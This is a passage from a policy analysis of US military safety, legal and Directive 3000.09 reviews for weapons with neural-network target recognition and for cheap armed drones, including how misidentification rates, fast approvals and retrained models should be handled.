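The policy can stay in force even if it loses the staff and money needed to carry it out. In March 2025, American newspapers reported plans to close the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Federal law requires a report to Congress on the center, but the Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* covers only the year to September 2024, before the reported cuts.

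### The case for leaving it to law and command

Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that no board has when it reviews a weapon. A civilian truck can become a lawful target if it is carrying ammunition, and a soldier stops being one by surrendering. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Mistakenly attacking a civilian vehicle is not necessarily a crime if the mistake was reasonable and the commander took proper precautions.

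The effect of a recognizer's errors also depends on where a commander uses it. Suppose a network recognizes 90 percent of armored vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for armored ones. A group of munitions searches an area containing T armored vehicles and C civilian ones, examines each vehicle once, and attacks everything the network identifies as armored. The share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles is:

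0.01C / (0.01C + 0.9T)

The result can be very different in two places:

| Place | Armored vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Expected correct attacks | Expected wrong attacks | Share of attacks on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 50 | 2 | 45 | 0.02 | About 1 in 2,250 |
| Town | 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 10 | About 69 percent |

A commander might reasonably use the munition in the desert, but using it the same way in the town would be indefensible. If a board approved or rejected the network based on its 1 percent error rate, the decision would be wrong for one of these places.

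Safety boards also have no standard for acceptable civilian harm. Almost any recognizer used near civilians would be a High risk on the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, so an assistant secretary would have to accept the risk every time for a Navy weapon. If nearly every munition needed that signature, it would soon become routine. A board's approval could also make commanders less careful, much as the West Point cadets followed an AI's advice more often when told it had been extensively tested.

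These are good reasons not to let a safety board decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, but weaker reasons to keep the error rate out of the safety review, because the desert and town calculations require that rate.

### What a legal weapons review asks

A legal weapons review is a government's check that a weapon can be used within the law of war. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must carry one out for new weapons. The United States has not joined, but according to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, it has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and a department directive requires them today.

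The department's *Law of War Manual* has reviewers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody could use it consistently with the rules that protect civilians. The munition in the table would probably pass, because it has a lawful use in the desert. A lawyer can recommend restrictions, such as keeping it out of towns, but to judge which ones make sense, the lawyer needs to know how often it misidentifies ordinary vehicles as armored ones.

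The legal review does not approve any particular attack, and it sets no general numerical limit on misidentification. A modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs its own legal review. Retraining the network could be such a modification, but someone first has to decide that new weights count as one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. It also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts.

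A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. This standard is stricter than the department's 2021 precepts for unmanned systems. An operator who approves "armored vehicles inside this square" before launch may be "in the loop" under the precepts but has not selected a specific group, so the munition is autonomous under the directive.

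An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Before the weapon is fielded, they check that testing was realistic, a legal review is complete, and the program will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those approved.

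The directive comes close to treating misidentification as a hazard. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, a definition that would cover the bus. It counts decoys and unexpected battlefield situations, along with coding errors, as possible causes of failure. It also requires system safety work under MIL-STD-882E, matched to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This text makes it hard to argue that striking the wrong vehicle falls entirely outside system safety.

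The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. Programs must reduce them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The undersecretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The senior review does not cover many weapons that could misidentify targets. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons that could act autonomously in the semi-autonomous class. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases from urgent or massed attacks, provided they engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, even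 though Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing rules.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public learns much less, and a Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

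This may soon change because President Trump ordered the department on June 5, 2026, to rewrite the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department does not appear to have published a replacement, and Wood and Hamilton still used the existing review as their main example on September 23.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing or weaken human judgment. He raised the danger to American and allied troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defense act would write the requirement for human judgment into law. A separate Senate bill, *To provide for design and safety requirements* (2026), would also cover semi-autonomous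 weapons.

### Bad target data and the Minab strike

A weapon can hit the wrong place without misrecognizing anything. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose Maven software helped the military process targets, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026).

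If outdated intelligence was the cause, the weapon may have flown exactly where its users sent it. More tests of its guidance software would not have helped, and a board reviewing that software would have found no defects. The remedy would be to check when someone last verified the target and whether the building's use had changed. If planning software had recommended the school or hidden a warning, engineers would need to examine that software. The case would resemble a recognizer mistaking a bus for a tank only if the weapon itself had selected the school in flight.

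Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily cover the planning software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to include mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate targets. A better recognizer inside the weapon would do little to solve that problem.

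### An error rate without an owner

For the loitering munition, the responsible offices could each have a different view of the network's 1 percent error rate:

| Process | Main question | Limit on misidentification | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | What can the weapon do? | Whatever its requirements specify | Testers report, and others decide |
| Safety review | Has the program identified and reduced the hazards? | The risk matrix, if the program counts misidentification as a mishap | The risk acceptance authority |
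| Legal weapons review | Could anyone use the weapon lawfully? | No general number | Government lawyers give a legal opinion |
| Directive 3000.09 review | Do the design, testing and intended use satisfy the policy? | "Acceptable levels" | Three senior officials |
| Decision to attack | Is this attack lawful and worthwhile? | The law of war and the rules of engagement | The commander |

Suppose a munition's operator must confirm each target from a small picture, so the program classes the munition as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. The lawyer finds that the munition can be used lawfully against tanks in open country. The program's safety package covers early arming and launch accidents but leaves out the target-recognition network, because the program considers target choice an operational matter. The testers find that the network meets its overall accuracy requirement and put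 the error rate for civilian vehicles in an appendix. The commander receives a manual that says the munition recognizes armored vehicles.

Each office can defend its decision, but nobody has compared the 1 percent error rate with the number of buses in the town or formally accepted the risk of misidentification. The program manager accepted only the risk of launch accidents, and the commander approved an attack without knowing the error rate.

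A more sensible division would make the safety board responsible for the measurement and the commander for the decision to use the weapon. The program would list misidentification as a hazard, measure its rate separately for buses, ambulances, friendly trucks and other important objects, and report how the rate changes in smoke or snow. The board would judge whether the evidence supported those figures. The undersecretary for research could set a minimum standard for all recognizers, while lawyers and commanders set stricter limits for particular places. The figures would have to accompany the munition into the field, because commanders need them to decide whether to use it in a desert or a town.

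Even this arrangement would depend on somebody repeating the measurements after the software is retrained or the enemy starts using decoys. It would also give more people sensitive information about the weapon's weaknesses, so the military would probably classify the figures. NOTUS reports on a bill that would send incident reports and details of AI safety tests to Congress, which would allow some outside scrutiny without making the information public.

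Wood and Hamilton would bring in legal and operational advisers much earlier. They propose embedding the advisers in defense companies, which could ask for advice as they develop a weapon but could also ignore it. Reviews would then run alongside development instead of starting when the weapon was nearly finished. Wood and Hamilton argue that late reviews leave the military behind the technology and force developers to redo every version built on an undiscovered defect. They also warn that even small changes to a dataset or training process can significantly change a model's behavior, a problem that cutting paperwork does not solve.

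An adviser at the munition company might have asked about buses while the developers could still collect more pictures of them. That is a good reason to try Wood and Hamilton's proposal, though a company under pressure to deliver might not ask the question or might dislike the answer. They intend the proposal to help legal reviews, Directive 3000.09 reviews, and test and evaluation, which they say draw on the same evidence, but they do not include the safety boards. Adding a safety engineer to the advisory team would be a cheap way to get the recognizer's error rate into the hazard list before the design is finished.

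## Fast safety approval for cheap armed drones

Safety reviewers need a design that stays the same long enough to examine, which a cheap attack drone may never have. Its maker may change the radio when the enemy learns to jam it, then retrain the guidance network when a new vehicle appears at the front. Since 2025, the Pentagon and the Army have introduced faster ways to approve small drones, their warheads and the weapons that shoot drones down.

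### Why full review fits poorly

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Army squad have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo*. He also let troops modify small drones in the field. Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes," and he reclassified those weighing up to 55 pounds as consumable supplies. Some soldiers had been reluctant to fly them because a crash could lead to an investigation into lost property.

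Comparing drones to munitions is a weak argument for a lighter safety review, because the safety boards examine munitions most closely, though the comparison makes sense for accounting. The other changes that Breaking Defense lists concern purchasing and training, and none of them reduces the boards' powers. The permission to modify drones still causes a problem, because the boards approve a recorded configuration that a soldier with basic tools can change within hours.

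The Army was then looking for up to 10,000 drones at under $2,000 each. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program has since ordered 30,000 drones after its first competition, according to The Jerusalem Post. For the second competition, 49 companies brought about 79 drone systems to the qualifying round, and 19 companies qualified.

A safety review adds little to the cost of a cheap drone unless frequent design changes force the program to repeat it. If a review costs $500,000 and covers 30,000 identical drones, it adds about $17 to the cost of each $2,000 drone. If the maker changes the design so often that the program needs a new review for every 1,000 drones, review adds $500 per drone, a quarter of the price.

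For a joint review, the program has to submit its safety data package at least 45 days before the meeting. If a drone's software changes every two weeks, it will be about three versions newer by then, so the boards will be reviewing a version that is no longer being built.

### Safety releases and a five-day confirmation

The Army's quickest form of safety approval is the safety release, an official statement that troops may use a system in a specific test, exercise or operation, within stated limits. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) issues one when soldiers try out equipment that the Army has not formally adopted. Its evaluators list the hazards, use tests or analysis to check that the precautions work, and determine the remaining risk.

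These releases used to specify one unit, one place and an expiry date. *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) describes a looser system, in which ATEC rates each hazard both with and without the recommended precautions so that a commander can decide whether a precaution is worth taking. For example, if charging batteries indoors were a Serious risk and charging them outdoors a Medium one, a commander in a blizzard could knowingly choose to charge them indoors. ATEC has also moved the authority to sign releases to the lowest level and waived the requirement for some releases.

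A release can now have no expiry date, as long as nobody changes the system's hardware or software. ATEC has also written group releases for small commercial drones, but only for unarmed models on a government list of cleared drones. An armed drone normally still needs its own release. Around the time of three large events in late 2025, ATEC's evaluators wrote more than 34 releases for small drones, drone payloads and counter-drone equipment, so separate releases were evidently manageable at that scale.

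ATEC worked even faster in April 2026 on Skyhammer, a British-built weapon against drones and slow missiles. An air defense brigade needed a safety confirmation for a demonstration starting on April 22, and ATEC delivered it five days after the request. *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS* (Harris, 2026) reports that the test manager, Karen Mannix, reviewed the system's manuals and resolved questions with the manufacturer. She attributed the speed to nearly 20 years of test experience and the company's quick answers.

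Five days is enough for an expert to check whether the manuals deal with the obvious hazards, but it leaves little time for new tests. In June, ATEC staff joined an operational assessment, partly to validate the confirmation. The Army would consider issuing Skyhammer to troops only after a successful assessment. This order of work is sensible for a weapon in a supervised demonstration, but it would be less suitable for a neural network, whose behavior no manual can fully describe.

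### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth went further for counter-drone weapons in a memorandum dated September 28, 2026, and released on October 2. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which relays the department's announcement, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A task force called JIATF-401 coordinates these reviews with the portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In July, Williams (2026) reported the creation of the manager's post in *Under new management*.

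The task force also keeps a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions, as Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). If the Army has found that an interceptor's battery can catch fire and has approved a storage box for it, the Air Force can start from that finding and focus on what differs at an air base.

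Other provisions discourage delays in approval. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and send the task force a written reason for every denial. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. When testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk, officials should use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. For example, a board might approve an interceptor for six months at one base, on condition that everyone stays at least 50 meters from the launcher.

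Hegseth then issued a corrected copy dated November 5. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concern which government lawyers coordinate legal advice and receive completed legal reviews, and do not affect the weapons safety rule.

Recording the risk of inaction is reasonable, because a board that delays a good weapon seldom hears about the people it might have protected. But the incentives favor approval, because an official who refuses has to explain the decision to the task force, while one who approves a dangerous weapon may have nothing to explain until there is an accident. The memorandum does not authorize compromises to the safety of the public or service members, so a board can still refuse if it documents its reasons well.

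The ban on repeated reviews also applies only when the system, configuration and use all match those already reviewed. For example, a board might approve an interceptor drone for knocking down other drones over an American base. If a unit then wanted to fly it into trucks, that would be a new use, and the earlier review would not cover it.

### One warhead for many drones

The Pentagon and the Army have tried to save time on attack drones by standardizing the warhead. Suppose buyers could choose among five warheads and 79 drones. Checking every combination separately would take 395 reviews. If every warhead fitted every drone through one approved interface, reviewers could check each warhead and each drone against the interface once, for a total of 84 reviews.

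In May 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit named five preferred suppliers of drone payloads: Bravo Ordnance, Kela Technologies, Kraken Kinetics, Mountain Horse Solutions and Northrop Grumman. They won a prize competition for low-cost payloads that could work with any drone design, according to *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026). The unit praised their designs as cost-effective and suited to mass production. Those qualities don't establish that a munition is safe, so a preferred munition still has to satisfy a fuze board.

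The Army's Armaments Center has its own design standard for drone payloads, the Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit, which companies can also use. *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* (Barth, 2026) describes an electronic safe-and-arm device that snaps onto interchangeable warheads. The device detects which warhead is attached and adapts its safety and firing settings. Instructions in the pilot's video goggles then guide the soldier through the arming sequence.

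Recognizing the warhead is a safety-significant function. Suppose a small warhead needs 50 meters of separation and a large one needs 150. If the device misidentifies the large warhead as the small one, it could arm while the drone is still close enough to kill its operator. Ordinary code can guard against this, for example by reading an identification number from the warhead and not arming if the number is missing or invalid.

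Whether an arming device is safe also depends on the airframe. Suppose the device uses a ten-second delay and its warhead needs 100 meters of separation. A drone flying straight at 20 meters per second will be 200 meters away when the delay ends, but a heavily loaded one flying at 5 meters per second will be only 50 meters away. An approval that covers many airframes must therefore state the minimum speed and other conditions each must meet, or require the device to measure distance.

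On March 30, 2026, the Florida-based drone maker XTEND (2026) announced that the Army's fuze board had granted a "limited operational assessment approval" for the company's high-voltage safety and arming system. The system is for first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles. XTEND said it was the first US company to receive such an assessment.

In an August update, XTEND (2026) still called the approval limited and said the system was going through a combat evaluation. The company also warned investors that it might not obtain full or final safety approval. Both announcements come from the company, and neither gives the conditions of the approval. But the warning to investors is fairly good evidence that the approval is limited, since XTEND had no commercial reason to understate the approval.

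XTEND advertises "moving critical safety and arming functions into software", but the fuze board's guidance assumes that software will almost always fail. The board may have relied on hardware that XTEND does not describe. XTEND does say that the system generates high voltage only when it executes a command, which reduces the danger from stray currents.

The fast routes cover different weapons and speed up different decisions:

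| Measure | Weapons covered | What becomes faster |
|---|---|---|
| Drone memorandum, July 2025 | Small drones, including attack drones | Purchasing and changes in the field |
| ATEC safety releases, December 2025 | Drones and counter-drone equipment in tests and experiments | Permission for soldiers to use them |
| XTEND approval, March 2026 | Attack drones | Operational assessment of one arming system |
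| Skyhammer confirmation, April 2026 | One counter-drone weapon | An overseas demonstration |
| Preferred munitions, reported June 2026 | Attack drones | Choice of payload, without a safety approval |
| Hegseth's memorandum, October 2026, corrected in November | Counter-drone weapons only | Reuse of safety reviews, and decisions on requests |

### The March 2026 accident memo

CBS News obtained a March 2026 Army memo describing an accident with a small drone. Special Forces soldiers were troubleshooting the drone when its explosive detonated while being disconnected, according to The Daily Beast. One soldier suffered a concussion and minor cuts to the arm and face. The memo's author suspected static electricity, or stray current caused by a poorly secured relay, an electrically operated switch.

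The explosion happened inside a building, and the soldier has since returned to duty, according to AlterNet's *Army specialist warns Pentagon basic safeguards 'are being ignored'*. A civilian explosive safety specialist at Fort Polk in Louisiana wrote the memo and sent it to the safety director of Army Special Operations Command. The specialist warned that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored" in the department's rush to deal with drones, and that this would lead to more accidents.

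The official response did not address that warning. A spokesperson for an Army center said it had received no request to investigate. The center investigates an accident only if the damage to equipment exceeds a certain cost, or if somebody dies or is permanently injured.

That threshold depends on the actual outcome. Under MIL-STD-882E, the hazard would probably be Catastrophic even though this soldier recovered, because an explosive that detonates as a soldier disconnects it could easily kill. With so many armed drones on order, the Army would do better to investigate accidents that could have killed someone than to wait for a death.

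Neither news account attributes the accident to a learned component. The suspected fault is a familiar electrical one that safe-and-arm devices guard against. One accident can't show whether accidents are becoming more common, but it supports the specialist's narrower point that soldiers who improvise armed drones still need ordinary explosive safety.

### Delay and haste both cost lives

Supporters of faster approval point to the people drones are already killing. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum, quoted by DVIDS, attributed most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to drones. During the war with Iran, an attack in Kuwait killed six American service members and wounded more than 20. In CBS News' *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, survivors said their unit was unprepared to defend itself.

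The need for attack drones may also be urgent. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* that the Army must adopt drones quickly to succeed in future wars. He cites reports that American units did badly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany.

In principle, a review is worth its delay if it prevents more deaths than occur while troops wait:

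q × K > L × t

Here q is the chance that the review finds and fixes a serious defect, K is the number of deaths the defect would have caused, L is the number of lives the weapon would save each month, and t is the delay in months. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save one life every two months at an exposed base, and a review takes two months. The delay would result in one more death on average. If the review has a 10 percent chance of preventing five deaths, it saves half a life on average, so the base should have the weapon now. For a unit training at home, L is close to zero, and the same review is clearly worthwhile.

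These numbers are invented, and nobody knows K in advance. But the comparison supports conditional approvals, which allow a weapon to be sent to the exposed base while the review continues for everyone else. It is also a reason to record the conditions carefully, because otherwise a weapon approved for an emergency may be used in routine training.

A drone's low price is a poor reason for a weaker review of its warhead. The Pentagon planned to help produce roughly 340,000 drones over two years, according to The Daily Beast. If each were armed and had a one in 10,000 chance of detonating before launch, about 34 would explode near the people handling them. At the fuze standard's limit of one in a million, the expected number of explosions is 0.34. Because the same arming device could be used on many drones, a thorough review of it would cost very little per drone and could prevent many accidents.

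### Whether a retrained model is a material change

A drone's guidance software may change even if its arming device stays the same for years. A pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen and have a neural network follow it in the camera image until impact. This is called terminal guidance, and it helps when jamming or a hill cuts the radio link in the last seconds of flight. If the network switches to another vehicle after the link fails, nobody can correct it. Because the pilot chose the original target, the Pentagon would normally class the drone as semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review for autonomous weapons.

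Suppose the maker retrains the network every month to cope with new camouflage but doesn't change the hardware, code or intended use. If the drone were an interceptor covered by the October memorandum, its maker might argue that the new weights are an improvement and don't need a repeat review.

The department's announcement does not define a material change, and its wording is hard to apply to a neural network. The announcement allows a repeat review only if the change creates a new risk, but reviewers cannot find new risks by inspecting the network's weights. The program would have to test the network to learn whether it could skip the review, and those tests are a large part of what the review would examine.

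ATEC's rule on safety releases is clearer, because a release without an expiry date depends on the software staying unchanged. Under MIL-STD-882E, software includes data as well as instructions, so new weights should count as a change. The joint review process also requires another review when a software update might affect safety. The October memorandum is most sensibly read as treating retraining as material whenever the network can influence where an armed weapon goes.

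The Army's fuze board has a narrower role. It reviews modifications that affect fuze safety, according to Barth, so a maker should not need to return to the board with a new guidance network as long as fixed logic still controls arming. Keeping learned software out of the fuze is therefore practical as well as safer, because the maker can retrain the guidance every month without reopening the arming approval. But somebody else has to review the guidance, and a program should not present the fuze board's approval as if it covered the guidance too.

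Makers reasonably object to repeating the full review. If each update meant another 45-day wait, they would update less often, and soldiers would go into battle with an old network that could make mistakes because it had not been trained on the enemy's latest camouflage. The program and the board could instead agree in advance on a fixed set of tests for updates. A retrained network would keep its approval if it passed and go to the board if it failed.

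### What to freeze, record and retest

The network should not learn while on an armed drone. The maker can train a new version at the factory, and the drone can check that it has an approved version by calculating a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, and the drone's software could then block an armed mission from starting. This check proves only that the drone has the right file, so the network still has to be tested.

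The camera is also part of the configuration. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon has tightened its rules on buying drone parts from American suppliers. A maker that replaces a foreign camera to comply might change the color, sharpness or angle of every image, and the network could then behave differently even with identical weights.

A minimum record for learned terminal guidance might look like this:

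| Item | What to record | What should prompt a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fingerprint and training data version | Retraining, pruning or compression |
| Camera and processor | Model, settings and image format | A replacement part or new settings |
| Decision rules | The score at which the drone abandons its target | Any change to the score |
| Approved use | Targets, terrain, weather and flight speed | A new target type or operating condition |
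| Field modifications | The drone's serial number and what the unit changed | Anything that affects the image, flight or firing circuit |

The last row may be the hardest to maintain. A unit that treats drones as consumable supplies has less reason to keep a history of each one. A soldier who attaches a heavier battery may not think of it as a safety change, but it could slow the drone enough to invalidate its arming delay.

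For the retest, the old and new networks should process the same videos so that reviewers can compare their results one video at a time. Suppose the old network loses its target in 30 of 1,000 videos and the new one loses it in 20. This looks like a simple improvement, but the full comparison might be:

| | New network succeeds | New network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old network succeeds | 955 | 15 |
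| Old network fails | 25 | 5 |

The new network has fixed 25 failures and introduced 15. Reviewers should watch the videos of the 15 new failures before accepting the update. If the drone loses track of a camouflaged tank and crashes in an empty field, the update is probably worth having. If it switches to civilian trucks, the maker has created a new risk while reducing the total number of failures.

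Frequent updates also give bad networks more chances to pass. If a maker submitted a network every two weeks for a year, and each lost its target in 1 percent of videos, the chance that at least one would pass all 300 independent videos would be about 73 percent. The program can reduce this danger by using more videos. It should also add new ones regularly, because developers who keep seeing failures on the same videos will gradually tune the network to them.

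### What published approvals leave out

XTEND does not explain in either announcement how anyone assessed learned terminal guidance. The approval it describes covers the arming system, although the company also sells software for autonomous missions under remote human supervision. Harris also does not describe any test of learned software for Skyhammer, or say whether the weapon uses such software.

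The Pentagon has also granted a safety milestone to CODiAQ, an armed four-legged robot, so it can undergo operational tests and combat evaluations. In a statement quoted by HeliOps, the government program manager, Michael Trexler, emphasized system safety, operator control and risk management. These are sensible priorities for an armed robot, but the statement includes no results for any function that uses machine learning.

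Boards may have assessed learned guidance in documents that are not public. They could publish a useful summary without revealing how often a drone misses. It would list the network version, the test conditions, the number of independent trials in each condition and the changes that would end the approval. Without such a summary, a buyer told that a safety board has approved a drone should ask which part the board examined.
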